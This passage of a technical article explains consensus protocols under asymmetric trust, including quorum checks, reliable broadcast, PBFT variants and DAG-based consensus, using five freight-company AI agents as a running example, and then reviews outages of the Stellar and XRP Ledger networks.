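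How much this advantage matters depends on what the group records. Consistent broadcast is enough for payments from accounts with a single owner, as FastPay demonstrates. In the five-agent example, if agents 2 and 4 failed, agents 3 and 5 could still accept payments from correct senders, while under a four-of-five rule, no agent could. In the other three cases with two faults, though, only agent 3 could accept them. Assigning the last slot in the inspection bay's calendar needs consensus, so separate quorums wouldn't help there.

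That last conclusion depends on consensus needing at least depth 2. *Symmetry all the way down* treats this as established, citing the 2025 paper. But that paper proves that depth 1 is insufficient only for reliable broadcast, and leaves open whether it is enough for consensus. Nobody has published a consensus protocol for depth 1, but if one exists, the new result doesn't cover it.

A group that runs on shared quorums can still use its agents' separate lists to work out what those quorums should be. Merging the lists would violate Q3 in the five-agent example, because the merged list contains {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3}, which together cover all five agents. The compiler produces a working rule from the same lists, and nobody has to decide whose list is right.

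The compiler drops suspicions that too few developers share. If only A's developer is worried about the hosting company and the other four allow for any one failure, the compiler gives the freight group plain four-of-five quorums, and A's worry has no effect. If B and C add {D, E} to their lists, the compiler also produces the quorum {A, B, C}, so the group can keep its record going when the hosting company fails. A's developer only has to persuade the companies that run B and C, whose nodes would still be running. D's and E's developers don't have to change their own lists or admit that their hosting is a risk.

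## Running the agreement protocol

Once the quorums are settled, the developers can start their nodes. Each node then mainly has to determine which message to send next and whose messages to wait for before sending it. Reliable broadcast, which gets one message to everyone, is the simplest protocol in which peers have to respond to one another's messages, and the protocols that build a log reuse its steps.

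### Reliable broadcast, message by message

When all nodes share the same quorums, a node can spread a message by forwarding the signatures that convinced it. When nodes have separate lists, those signatures may not convince other nodes. In the five-agent example, signatures from agents 2, 3 and 4 convince agent 3 but not agent 1, which needs four. Cachin and Tackmann instead adapted a protocol by Gabriel Bracha that adds another round of messages and needs no signatures, as long as each node knows which peer sent each message.

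1. The sender sends its message to every node.
2. Each node repeats the first version it receives from the sender to everyone, as an "echo", and ignores any later version.
3. When a node has matching echoes from one of its quorums, it sends everyone a "ready" for that version.
4. A node that hasn't sent a ready yet also sends one when it has matching readies from one of its kernels.
5. When a node has matching readies from one of its quorums, it accepts the message.

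Suppose agent 4, which is faulty, has to announce the day a customs clearance ends. It tells agents 1 and 5 "Monday" and agents 2 and 3 "Tuesday". It also sends each of them an echo that matches what it told them.

| Agent | Matching echoes | Quorum of echoes? | Why it sends "ready: Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday from 1, 4, 5 | No, it needs four | Readies from 3 and 5, a kernel |
| 2 | Tuesday from 2, 3, 4 | No, it needs four | Readies from 3 and 5, a kernel |
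| 3 | Tuesday from 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Echoes from its quorum |
| 5 | Monday from 1, 4, 5 | No, it needs agent 3 | Ready from 3, a kernel |

Agent 3 sends the first ready message. Agent 5 sends one next because agent 3 by itself is one of its kernels, and agents 1 and 2 send theirs once they have heard from both. All four correct agents now have ready messages from 1, 2, 3 and 5, which include a quorum for each of them. They all accept Tuesday, even though agent 4 told two of them Monday.

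If agent 4 had sent no echoes, agent 3 would have received only two echoes for Tuesday. No agent would have sent a ready message, and none would have accepted anything. Reliable broadcast allows this when the sender is faulty.

Agent 4's best chance of splitting the group is to convince agent 3 of one day and agent 5 of the other, since those two need the fewest echoes. This fails because both need agent 3's echo, and agent 3 sends only one. Agent 5's only quorum is {1, 3, 5}, and agent 3 belongs to all of its own quorums. Every other pair of quorums also shares at least one agent besides agent 4. In the edited lists that failed the B3 check, agent 5 could act on {4, 5}, which shares only the liar, agent 4, with {2, 3, 4}.

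The kernel rule can't lead guild members to send a ready for the losing version. Each guild member has a quorum made up entirely of guild members, and every kernel for that member overlaps this quorum. A guild member that sends a ready because of a kernel has therefore received a ready from at least one other guild member. So the first guild member to send a ready for a version must have received echoes for it from a quorum.

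The kernel rule also gets the message to everyone. When a wise node accepts, it has received readies from a quorum whose correct members overlap every quorum of every other wise node. Those members therefore include a kernel for each of the other wise nodes, so those nodes send readies too.

This version of the protocol needs a guild, whereas the later one for depth 3 doesn't. Naive nodes may never accept a message. In a six-node example from Cachin and Tackmann, two faulty nodes using consistent broadcast make a naive node accept the wrong message. With reliable broadcast, the naive node sends a ready for the wrong message, but no other correct node does, so it never accepts. *APBFT* (Bernhard, 2025) cites a lemma from earlier work that whenever a guild exists, every quorum of every correct node contains a guild member. A naive node therefore can't collect a full quorum of readies for a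 version that the guild rejected.

Most of the protocol's overhead is message traffic. With n nodes, one broadcast takes n − 1 messages from the sender, then n(n − 1) echoes and n(n − 1) readies, which is 44 messages for five nodes.

### PBFT with the shared rule

Repeating this broadcast gives every node the same messages, but not necessarily in the same order. To build a log, which needs a common order, the developers can either combine their lists into one shared rule and run a standard consensus protocol, or choose a protocol that works with the separate lists.

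*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, from 1999, describes the best-known candidate for the first route, usually called PBFT. One node at a time acts as leader:

1. The leader assigns a request to the next position in the log and sends this proposal to everyone.
2. Each other node checks that it hasn't accepted a different proposal from this leader for the same position, and sends everyone a "prepare".
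3. A node that has the proposal and matching prepares, together from a quorum, sends everyone a "commit".
4. A node with matching commits from a quorum carries out the request, after all those in earlier positions.

The prepares stop a leader from getting two different requests into position 41, for the same reason that echoes stop a split. The commits matter when the group changes its leader. Suppose agent 1 recorded an entry as soon as it had a quorum of prepares, and then lost its connection. The next leader might never hear of that entry and could put something else at position 41. By waiting for commits, agent 1 ensures that a quorum knows about the entry. A new leader has to collect reports from a quorum before it proposes anything, so at least one correct node will tell it about the entry.

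Each node also runs a timer. If a request takes too long, the node asks for a new leader and attaches its evidence of any entries that reached a quorum of prepares. The next node in a fixed rotation takes over and proposes those entries again. The nodes wait longer each time so that, once the network becomes timely, their timers eventually exceed its delays.

With five nodes, an ordinary entry takes 40 messages (4 proposals, 16 prepares and 20 commits). The 1999 paper reported that a file service replicated this way was 3% slower than a standard one on a single server.

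To use the compiled rule in PBFT, the developers have to replace the usual 2f + 1 count with a test for a shared quorum and the f + 1 count with a test for a shared kernel. They also need a proof of the protocol that covers general quorums, not just thresholds.

The two-step check introduced with the compiler handles quorums with at most 2n ordinary checks each time. Amores-Sesar and colleagues argue in *Symmetry all the way down* that overhead proportional to n is unavoidable for a compiled rule, because the rule may depend critically on one node's list, and nobody knows in advance which node's.

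Kernels don't need a separate list because, as Bernhard shows, a set of nodes contains a kernel exactly when the nodes outside it don't contain a quorum. Under the compiled rule for the five agents, a quorum needs four agents, including agent 3. There is no quorum without agent 3, so agent 3 is a kernel by itself. Any two of the other agents also form a kernel, because only three agents remain without them.

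Bernhard found a similar shortcut for the older shared rule, which consists of the smallest guilds. Listing all these guilds is intractable in general, since even finding the smallest one is NP-hard. But a node can test a given set of senders with the elimination procedure used for finding depths. If any sender remains, the node has enough messages.

### Common coins

PBFT stays safe on a slow network but may stop making progress. Protocols that keep going without any timing assumption need randomness. If each node tosses its own coin, as in Ben-Or's protocol, the tosses may take exponentially many rounds to match. A common coin gives every node the same toss. The coin has to be fair, and its value has to stay hidden until enough nodes have asked for it, because an attacker who knew it earlier could delay selected messages and keep the nodes divided.

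Zanolini used such a coin in the first asynchronous consensus protocol for asymmetric trust, which settles yes-or-no questions. In each round the nodes exchange votes, and each waits for reports from one of its quorums before looking at the coin:

| Votes reported by the quorum | Coin | What the node does |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes | Yes | Tells the others that it is ready to decide yes |
| Only yes | No | Keeps yes for the next round |
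| Both | Either | Adopts the coin's value for the next round |

("Only no" works the same way.) Each toss has at least an even chance of bringing the nodes to the same vote, so the expected number of rounds is constant. A node makes its final decision when it has matching decision messages from a quorum.

The 2014 protocol that Zanolini started from had a little-known flaw. An attacker who controlled the order of messages could stop the correct nodes from ever deciding. The protocol's designers fixed this in 2015 by adding many more steps, but Zanolini found a repair that keeps the simpler original structure.

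The coin itself is a bigger practical obstacle. Bernhard considered the published coin for asymmetric trust impractical and did not implement it.

### Building the log as a graph

Keeping a log requires agreement on more than yes-or-no answers. In *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) adapted DAG-Rider, a protocol in which all nodes propose entries at once without needing a leader to collect them. DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph", a set of items connected by one-way references that never form a loop.

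In every round, each node puts new entries into a block, adds references to the blocks it received in the previous round, and sends the block by reliable broadcast. Four rounds make up a wave. At the end of a wave, the common coin picks one node, and that node's block from the wave's first round becomes the leader block. If enough fourth-round blocks lead back to the leader block, a node adds it to the log, along with every block it refers to directly or through other blocks. All nodes add these blocks in the same fixed order, so they need no extra messages to agree on the order, apart from those for the coin.

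An attacker can't selectively delay the leader block, because nobody knows which block it is until the wave is nearly over. If the coin picks a block that too few nodes have seen, the nodes skip it and wait for a later wave to include its contents.

Each wave has to end with many first-round blocks that every node has received. These blocks are the common core, and the procedure that produces them is called gather. In the original version, gather has three rounds. Each node first collects values from n − f nodes. It then sends out its collection and merges the n − f collections it receives. In the last round, it sends out the merged collection and merges again.

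A counting argument shows that this works with thresholds. If one of four nodes is faulty, each of the three correct nodes receives first-round collections from at least two correct nodes, counting itself. The three correct senders therefore account for at least six receipts, so at least one sender's collection reached two correct nodes. Any three nodes include one of those two, so every node gets that collection in the last round.

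### When replacing the thresholds fails

Protocol designers usually adapt a protocol to asymmetric trust by replacing "n − f nodes" with "one of my quorums" and "f + 1 nodes" with "one of my kernels". This substitution worked for reliable broadcast, but Amores-Sesar and colleagues found that it fails for gather. They give a counterexample with 30 nodes, all of them correct.

Nodes 1 to 15 form six groups of five, and any two groups share exactly one node. Each node has a single quorum of six, consisting of one of these groups and one node numbered 16 to 30. For example, node 1's quorum is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 16}, and node 2's is {1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 17}. Any two quorums overlap, so the lists pass B3.

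Now suppose messages from each node's own quorum always arrive first. After three rounds, every node's final collection still lacks some values from nodes 16 to 30:

| Node | Missing after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28, 29, 30 |
| 2 | 21, 22, 25 |
| 5 | 18, 20, 29 |
| 6 | 17, 19, 26 |
| 8 | 16, 19, 23 |
| 13 | 21, 24, 27 |

Each value from 16 to 30 is missing from at least one of these six nodes. Every first-round collection contains at least one of those values, so no collection reached every node, and there is no common core. The counting argument fails because the quorums are so small. A collection reaches six nodes on average, and a quorum of six out of 30 can easily include none of them.

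The result exposes a weakness in the method more than a risk to small groups. Amores-Sesar and colleagues note that three rounds always produce a common core when there are fewer than 16 nodes, so the five freight nodes would not have this problem. More rounds would help in larger groups, but the number needed grows with the logarithm of n.

Their own version keeps the number of rounds constant by making nodes wait. When a node sends its first collection, its peers acknowledge it. Once the node has acknowledgements from a quorum, it announces that it is ready. A node sends a confirmation when it has received ready announcements from a quorum or confirmations from one of its kernels. It stops acknowledging and sends its merged collection only after it has received confirmations from a quorum. By then, at least one guild member's first collection has reached a quorum, which overlaps every quorum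 that the other guild members may hear from next.

The full protocol builds these waiting steps into each wave. It succeeds after an expected number of waves of at most

n / (size of the smallest quorum)

For the five agents, this is 5/3 (about 1.7) waves, compared with 1.5 for DAG-Rider with thresholds. For the 30 nodes in the counterexample, the bound is five waves.

With five nodes, one wave takes about 940 messages, not counting the coin. The 20 reliable broadcasts take 44 messages each, and acknowledgements, announcements and confirmations add another 60. A wave can carry 20 blocks, which works out to about 47 messages per block, close to PBFT's 40 per entry. In either protocol, a single proposal can contain many requests.

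The guarantees require a guild. The protocol also needs unlimited memory to treat all nodes fairly, so Amores-Sesar and colleagues call it unfit for a practical system. They report no measurements. Faster protocols of this type exist, such as Mysticeti, which runs on the Sui blockchain and has exceeded 200,000 transactions a second. But Mysticeti relies on thresholds and doesn't use a common core, so the new version of gather can't adapt it to separate lists.

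### Leaders and readers with different trust

*Heterogeneous Paxos* (Sheff et al., 2020) extends Paxos, a family of leader-based consensus protocols, to Byzantine faults and unequal trust. In Bernhard's summary, each participant that reads the result, called a learner, chooses its own quorums. A graph connects every pair of learners that should agree, and each connection lists which sets of non-Byzantine nodes are enough to guarantee that agreement. The freight group could use this to set different standards for different pairs. The haulier and the warehouse might require matching records even if two other nodes send false information, while an auditor who only reads the log might accept a weaker guarantee.

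Zanolini proposed a version of PBFT for separate lists, but left open how the nodes should replace a faulty leader. Bernhard added this step. A node complains when its timer expires or one of its kernels has complained, and moves to the next leader once one of its quorums has complained. As long as there is a guild, faulty nodes can't force a change of leader by themselves, because no guild member moves on unless at least one guild member's timer has expired.

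Naive nodes may still get stuck with an old leader, and a wise node that depends on them may then get stuck too. Bernhard also designed a second version, APBFT, and proved it correct for executions with a guild.

All these consensus protocols for separate lists are now much less appealing for groups like the five freight companies. *Symmetry all the way down* counts *Heterogeneous Paxos* and the asynchronous protocols among those whose nodes know everyone's lists, and such nodes could compile a shared rule instead. According to the paper, a protocol designed for separate lists might still have one advantage in avoiding the extra quorum checks.

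### How fast the protocols run

Bernhard implemented Zanolini's PBFT variant and the randomized protocol, in what the thesis describes as the first empirical evaluation of the two approaches under asymmetric trust. The tests used groups of five, six and seven nodes from earlier papers. A client told all the nodes to start, and stopped the clock when it had decisions from a full quorum of any node. Each figure is the average of 50 runs, in seconds:

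| Nodes | Crashed nodes | PBFT variant | Randomized protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

(The group of five is not the one used as an example here, which has no guild left after two failures.)

The PBFT variant was faster when every node worked, and its lead grew with the size of the group. Crashes slowed it down a lot because it had to wait for each crashed leader's time to run out. If the first k leaders are faulty, the group loses at least

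Δ × k(k + 1) / 2

where Δ is the first waiting time, which Bernhard set to 200 milliseconds. Four faulty leaders in a row cost two seconds. If the freight companies set Δ to two seconds because their nodes communicate over the internet, the same bad luck would cost them 20 seconds.

The randomized protocol has no leader and took about the same time with or without crashes. However, Bernhard replaced its coin with a random number generator that started from the same seed on every node. The nodes therefore got matching tosses without the additional messages and computation a real coin would need, which makes the protocol look faster than it would be.

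The experiments also ran on a single computer, so the times include no real network delays. The faulty nodes only stayed silent. Bernhard expected lying nodes to have no further effect on performance, but left testing this to future work. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of crashed leaders than about how long a freight booking would take. Even so, delays of this size would hardly matter for dock bookings, so the developers can choose a protocol mainly for how it copes with failures.

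### What operators see when something goes wrong

The most common symptom is a round that doesn't finish. The operator, who looks after a company's node, should first check which peers have sent nothing. If the silent peers include one of the node's kernels, their silence explains the stall. Any two silent peers are enough to stall agent 1, while agent 5 stalls if either agent 1 or agent 3 is silent.

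If the silent peers don't include a kernel, the node has heard from a full quorum, so the problem must be mismatched messages. The correct agents would see this if agent 4 announced two different days and then sent no echoes. Agent 1, for example, would have echoes from four agents, two for Monday and two for Tuesday. Waiting longer wouldn't help, so the group needs a rule for abandoning such a broadcast.

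If only one node stalls, its developer may not have allowed for the current failure. The other developers should still pay attention, since some of their nodes may have the stalled node in their quorums.

Repeated leader changes can mean that several leaders in a row have crashed. If the changes continue after every node has had a turn, the timers may be too short for the network, or the failures may have left no guild. A single node with too short a timer can also cause them. Under Bernhard's complaint rule and the five agents' separate lists, a complaint from agent 1 makes agent 5 complain too, because agent 1 alone is a kernel for agent 5. Agents 1 and 5 together are a kernel for agents 2 and 4, and agent 3 follows once agent 2 has complained. A timer that is too short at agent 1 can therefore remove one leader after another. Under the compiled rule, one at agent 3 could do the same. Operators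 should record which agent complained first as well as how many did.

Conflicting certificates are more serious. If nodes sign their messages, each can keep the signatures that convinced it, and two nodes may find that they hold full quorums of signatures for different entries at the same position. This can't happen between two wise nodes with compatible lists, so at least one of the two developers didn't allow for the failures that occurred, somebody changed a list without repeating the B3 check, or a node has a bug.

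Unlike a stall, a conflict won't go away when the network recovers. The companies should stop acting on new entries and compare the two sets of signatures. If they remove a node that signed both entries and then resume, they have to run the compatibility check again, because every list that relied on that node will have changed.

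## What Stellar and the XRP Ledger show in operation

For more than a decade, two payment networks have let their participants choose whom to trust. The XRP Ledger started in 2012 and runs mainly on software from the company Ripple. Stellar followed in 2014, with support from the non-profit Stellar Development Foundation. In both, each operator chooses which peers' votes their node counts, and the nodes maintain one ordered log of payments. These nodes have crashed, stalled and installed faulty updates while handling real money, so their history provides evidence that proofs and laboratory tests do not.

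### How the XRP Ledger votes

Each XRP Ledger node has a Unique Node List, or UNL, of the peers it listens to. The log grows by one batch of payments at a time, and each batch produces a new version of all the accounts, called a ledger. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić (2020), in *Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus*, reconstructed the voting procedure from the source code:

1. Each node collects the payments it has heard about and proposes them as a batch.
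2. It compares its batch with the proposals of its listed peers, and keeps a disputed payment only if enough of them include it. The required share starts at 50% and rises to 65%, 70% and finally 95%, which pushes the nodes towards the same batch.
3. Once 80% of the proposals it counts match its own, the node applies the batch and sends out a signed "validation" of the resulting ledger.
4. Once 80% of its list has validated the same ledger, the node treats the payments as final.

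In 2020 this took four to five seconds. If a node's peers have validated a different ledger, the node may switch to their branch of the history only if that branch has enough support among the peers on its list that the undecided ones couldn't change the outcome.

If the five freight companies all listed one another, these rules would give them a four-of-five quorum. Every listed peer counts equally, so A can't use its list to express its worry about the hosting company that D and E share.

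### How much the lists have to overlap

Two nodes can record different payments if their lists of trusted peers overlap too little. Ripple's 2014 white paper put the necessary overlap at 20%, and Armknecht and colleagues raised it to over 40% in 2015. *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol* (2018), by Chase and MacBrough of Ripple, corrected both figures, although the results were inconvenient for the company.

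| Analysis | Overlap required | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | 20% of the larger list | Two different ledgers at the same position, if no node equivocates |
| Armknecht and colleagues | Over 40% of the larger list | The same |
| Chase and MacBrough | Over 40% of the average list | The same |
| Chase and MacBrough | About 61% | Two different ledgers at the same position, even if a fifth of each list equivocates |
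| Chase and MacBrough | Over 90% | Conflicting ledgers at any position, even if a fifth of each list equivocates |

If each list has 100 nodes, a ledger needs 80 validations. If two lists share 20 nodes, the record can split even when every node is honest. All 100 nodes on the first list might validate one ledger while the 80 nodes only on the second list validate another.

If the two lists share 41 nodes, at most 59 of the first node's 80 validations come from outside the second list. At least 21 nodes on the second list have therefore validated the first node's ledger, which leaves no more than 79 to validate a rival ledger.

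This argument assumes that no node can validate two conflicting ledgers at once. According to the white paper, peers would forward messages and notice the contradiction, but Chase and MacBrough point out that a network fault can keep peers from seeing both messages in time to prevent harm. If up to 20 nodes on each list may equivocate this way, the overlap has to grow by another 20 nodes, to 61.

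The 90% figure comes from the rule about switching branches. A correct node never validates two ledgers at the same position, but it may validate one, change branches and then validate a later ledger that contradicts it. Chase and MacBrough prove that this can't happen if more than half of every node's list consists of correct nodes that validated the original ledger. With an overlap of 91, at most 9 of the 80 validations come from outside the second list and at most 20 from liars:

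80 − 9 − 20 = 51

With an overlap of 90, only 50 would be left, which is not more than half. The bound is sufficient but may not be necessary, since a finer analysis of who trusts whom might allow less overlap.

A network can get stuck even if it never splits. Chase and MacBrough describe 102 honest nodes that use two lists with 99% overlap, one containing nodes 1 to 101 and the other nodes 2 to 102. Nodes 1 to 51 use the first list and have validated one branch, while nodes 52 to 102 use the second and have validated another. Each node sees a majority of its list, 51 of 101 nodes, on its own branch, so no node ever switches and only people can get the network going again.

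Chase and MacBrough proved that the network always recovers if all nodes use the same list and there is a period with timely messages and no faulty nodes. They presented the protocol as a temporary solution and proposed a replacement, Cobalt, which needs only 60% overlap and can't get stuck in this way. But *Quantum Disruption* (December 2025) still described the original design, in which each node waits for a supermajority of its own list.

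### One liar among seven nodes

Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić showed that one faulty node can split a network whose lists overlap by 60%. In their example, nodes 1, 2 and 3 list {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, while nodes 5, 6 and 7 list {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. Node 4 is faulty and sends the first group support for one payment and the second group support for a conflicting one. Each correct node then has support for its group's payment from four of the five nodes on its list, which meets the 80% threshold, so the two groups execute conflicting payments.

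The B3 check would have rejected these lists. Node 1 can act on {1, 2, 3, 4} and node 7 on {4, 5, 6, 7}. These quorums share only node 4, which could be the one faulty peer that each node allows for on its list.

According to the same paper, one liar can stall the network even if all nodes have the same list. Half of the correct nodes propose one payment, half propose another, and the liar tells each half that it supports their payment, so neither batch gets near 80%. The stall probably wouldn't last, because in the paper's pseudocode a disputed payment soon needs 65% support, which neither payment has. In any group of five or more, both halves should then drop their payment and agree on an empty batch.

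### Slices and quorums in Stellar

Stellar's operators can set different requirements for different groups of nodes, rather than treating every node they list equally. Mazières (2019) gives an example in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* of a node that requires agreement from at least one of the foundation's three nodes, a majority of IBM's nodes and two-thirds of some consortium's. Any set of nodes that meets all these requirements is one of that node's slices, and a quorum must contain a slice for each of its non-faulty members.

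A Stellar quorum is formed from slices that belong to different operators. Suppose the five agents in Cachin and Tackmann's example used their individual quorums as Stellar slices. Agent 3 has the slice {2, 3, 4}, but agents 2 and 4 each need four nodes, so this set is not yet a quorum. Adding agent 1 completes it, because {1, 2, 3, 4} contains a slice for every member. Adding agent 5 instead doesn't work, because agent 5 needs agent 1. The smallest quorums are the groups of four that include both agents 1 and 3.

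In an asymmetric quorum system, agent 3 could have acted as soon as it heard from {2, 3, 4}, but in Stellar it also has to wait until the members of its slice are satisfied. Amores-Sesar and colleagues report that Losa, Gafni and Mazières (2019) built this requirement into the definition of a quorum, which must contain a quorum for each of its members, and dropped fail-prone sets. A Stellar operator therefore specifies which nodes the operator's own node needs to agree with, but not which nodes may fail together.

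Nodes also don't need to know one another's slices in advance, because each node includes its slices in every message. A faulty node can stop others from recognising a quorum by lying about its slices, but it can't make a set look like a quorum to a node unless the set contains one of that node's own slices. An attacker can register thousands of fake nodes that form quorums among themselves, but they affect an honest node only if its operator, or an operator it depends on, has chosen to rely on them. This is an advantage over the open registration that let the warehouse outvote the freight group by adding ten nodes.

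The price, as in other systems where nodes don't know everyone's lists beforehand, is that nothing guarantees that the quorums overlap.

### Nominate, prepare and commit

Stellar nodes settle each question by federated voting, which resembles the echoes and readies of reliable broadcast:

1. A node votes for a statement and promises not to vote for anything that contradicts it.
2. It accepts the statement when it belongs to a quorum whose members have all voted for it or accepted it. It also accepts if the nodes that have already accepted overlap every one of its slices, even if it voted the other way.
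3. It confirms the statement when it belongs to a quorum whose members have all accepted it.

A vote may get stuck if the nodes split between two statements and neither side has a quorum. In the Stellar Consensus Protocol, nodes therefore vote in three stages on statements they can safely abandon.

In the nomination stage, nodes vote for batches of payments. Once a node has confirmed a batch, it stops nominating new ones and uses a fixed rule to combine all the batches it has confirmed. The nodes eventually arrive at the same combination, but no node can tell when this has happened.

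Each node numbers its current combination to make it a ballot. The nodes prepare the ballot by voting that no lower-numbered ballot with different contents will ever succeed. Once a node has confirmed this, it votes to commit the ballot, and the payments are final when it confirms the commit. If a ballot takes too long, the node moves to a higher number but keeps the contents of the highest ballot it has confirmed as prepared. Keeping the contents protects a batch that another node may already have recorded. A new leader in PBFT repeats the entries that earlier nodes had prepared for the same reason.

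*Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar and colleagues) lists this protocol as requiring both infinite depth (meaning a guild) and a network that eventually delivers messages on time. In the five-agent example, the network would therefore halt if agent 1 failed. Agent 5's operator could restart it by adding the slice {2, 3, 4, 5}, without anyone's approval.

### How few nodes could stop or split each network

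If any q of n nodes form a quorum, n − q + 1 silent nodes can halt the network, and 2q − n nodes that send conflicting messages can split it. This follows from the same counting that led to n > 3f.

In 2018, according to Chase and MacBrough, Ripple recommended that every node trust the same list of five nodes, though operators could add their own. With a quorum of four, two unresponsive nodes on that list could halt the network, and three that sent conflicting messages could split it.

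By February 2025, the recommended list had grown to 35 nodes, according to The Block's *XRP Ledger's hour-long halt sparks debate over consensus tradeoffs*. With a quorum of 28, it takes eight silent nodes to halt the network and 21 lying nodes to split it at a single position. The guarantee that also covers switching branches no longer holds once 11 nodes lie, because 28 − 11 is less than half of the list. The network had over 200 validators, the nodes that vote on ledgers, but a node with the recommended list ignored all except those 35.

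A shared list solves the overlap problem because identical lists overlap completely, but it also gives its publisher a great deal of power. Unlock Blockchain describes an update that added community-run nodes and removed an unresponsive one at a Korean university. Nodes that follow the published list receive such changes without their operators assessing the nodes added or removed.

Stellar's network was even more concentrated at first. In 2019, Minjeong Kim, Yujin Kwon and Yongdae Kim of KAIST found that if two nodes run by the Stellar Development Foundation failed, every other node would stop. They warned that an attacker could cause this by flooding the two nodes with traffic (The Next Web, 2019).

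Mazières accepted the finding but replied that the operators had since changed their slices, and that no two nodes could now halt the network. He also objected to judging a network by the smallest number of failures that could stop it. By that measure, he argued, the US banking system would look precarious, because a failure of the Federal Reserve's payment service would halt all 6,799 banks. He thought a network should be judged by which nodes are critical and how reliable they are. His point about measurement is reasonable. However, the network did halt the following month.

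### How Stellar stopped in 2019

Stellar's operators had spent months reducing their reliance on the foundation before the network went down for two hours. Co-founder Jed McCaleb said in The Block's *Stellar was down for 2 hours* (2019) that the network could now survive without the foundation's nodes, but could also halt while they were still running.

The Stellar Development Foundation's *Network halt* gives the most detailed account of how the Stellar network stopped. Many of the new nodes were less reliable than the ones they had replaced, and some had been offline or wrongly configured for weeks. On 15 May, the company Keybase took its node down for maintenance while several others were already having problems. At 13:14 Pacific time, the remaining nodes could no longer form a quorum.

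No payments went through for 67 minutes, but the copies of the log stayed consistent. The operators of the main nodes then agreed to remove unreliable peers from their configurations, and the log continued from where it had stopped.

This left only four organisations at the core of the network. Later, two of them no longer overlapped enough with the other two, so the operators took the network down again to fix the overlap. The earlier repair had restored liveness but endangered safety, which is always a risk when peers are removed from a quorum. A freight company would run the same risk if it hurriedly dropped an unresponsive partner without doing the B3 check.

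The Stellar Development Foundation's *Statement on Halted SDF Validators* (2021) reports that the foundation's own nodes stopped at about 1:00 on 6 April and came back at 11:28. The network's operators had been preparing for such an outage, and payments continued throughout because most of the other nodes were still working.

### How the XRP Ledger stopped in 2025

On 4 February 2025, the XRP Ledger stopped for about 64 minutes. The Block reports that David Schwartz, Ripple's chief technology officer, said nodes were still agreeing on batches but had stopped publishing their validations. Without validations, no ledger could become final, and the nodes' copies diverged. According to Unlock Blockchain, Daniel Keller of the node operator Eminence said shortly after the halt that all 35 nodes on the recommended list were making proposals.

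Schwartz first said that operators had stepped in to choose a common starting point. He later said that apparently only one had done anything, and that the network might have recovered by itself. In cryptonewz's *XRP Ledger ‘Self-Healed’ After Brief Downtime* (2025), he suggested that every node may have detected a problem and withheld its validations until the others validated. If so, correct nodes could stop the network even with no node offline, which counting how many failures a quorum can survive wouldn't have predicted.

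Developers have since changed how nodes leave a stalled round. *Prevent consensus from getting stuck in the establish phase* (Hennis, 2025) lets a node finish without 80% agreement on its whole batch if the votes on each disputed payment have stopped changing and at least 80% of nodes agree on each one. A node that has spent ten times as long as in the previous round gives up and notifies its peers that it is moving on without validating. This limit is at least 15 seconds and at most two minutes.

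The change reached operators in June with *rippled 2.5.0* (2025). Hennis doesn't say that the February halt prompted it. In September, *rippled 2.5.1* (2025) added another fix for stalled rounds.

### When all the nodes have the same bug

Software bugs have caused some of the most widespread failures. On 25 November 2024, several XRP Ledger nodes crashed and restarted at about the same time, and the network processed no transactions for ten minutes. *November 25 XRPL Bug* (2024) reports that 33 of the 35 nodes on the recommended list soon installed a corrected version. Having different owners gave the nodes little protection because they all ran the same program.

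Stellar had a similar experience in its first year. The Stellar Development Foundation's *Stellar outage post mortem sept 20, 2014* (2014) describes how several machines ran out of memory together, which stopped the network for 11 or 16 hours (the report gives both figures). Stellar had not yet introduced its present protocol, but even under that protocol, no choice of slices would have kept the network running if most of the machines had failed.

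A shared bug is harder to notice if it doesn't halt the network. According to the Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem* (2025), a new storage feature corrupted 478 entries, starting on 4 September 2025, and nobody noticed for 35 days. Consensus doesn't protect against this, because nodes that apply the same faulty rule to the same log all get the same wrong result. The foundation took another two weeks to resolve the problem, and most of the entries could be repaired.

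### What carries over to AI agents

The freight group's nodes would also run ordinary software, so the companies can expect similar trouble. If all five install the same program, one bad update can stop or corrupt every copy of the record. Fail-prone sets can't solve this, because a set containing all five nodes leaves no quorum. Using two or three different programs would not let the group keep running despite a bug in any one of them, for the same reason that three base models are too few. But it would expose some errors, because the copies would disagree. With only one program, the companies can at least install updates on different days and compare the results with records they keep outside the log, such as warehouse receipts.

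Mazières advises every company that issues a digital asset on Stellar to run a node, and everyone who cares about the asset's value to include that node in their slices. Their ledger then can't advance without the company that has to honour the asset. If the freight group followed the same advice, nobody would treat a dock booking as final until the warehouse's node had confirmed it. The warehouse could then block bookings by not responding, but a booking it doesn't recognise is worth little anyway.

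The case for preferring a halt to a split is weaker for freight than for payments. Mazières argues that delays are tolerable because traditional payments take days, whereas spending the same money twice is a disaster. A customs clearance that can wait until the afternoon can also tolerate a halt. But a lorry due at dock 3 at 14:00 can't wait 67 minutes for the record to recover, so the agents need instructions for the meantime, such as keeping to the last confirmed booking.

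These networks also give little evidence about a group whose members keep very different private lists. XRP Ledger operators mostly avoided the problem by adopting one recommended list, and Stellar depended on four core organisations at its most fragile moment. This fits the theoretical finding that common assumptions often suffice. The outages also don't show how the networks would cope with deliberate attacks, because where operators identified a cause, they blamed maintenance, memory shortages and software bugs rather than dishonest nodes.

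The biggest difference may be how people repaired the damage. Stellar's operators knew one another, shared a chat channel and could agree on new configurations within an hour. Five freight companies with signed contracts can do the same by telephone. The operators of agents that meet in an open network may never have been in contact, or may be asleep when the record stops.

Letting the agents edit the trust lists themselves would be risky. Mazières says that operators should work around an outage only after confirming that it isn't a serious software bug or an eclipse attack, in which an attacker cuts a node off from its honest peers. An agent that automatically drops silent peers would skip that check. An attacker who blocked messages between two halves of a group could then get each half to drop the other and continue alone. The group would end up with two conflicting records, even though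 the attacker controlled none of its nodes.

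## What happens when language models do the agreeing

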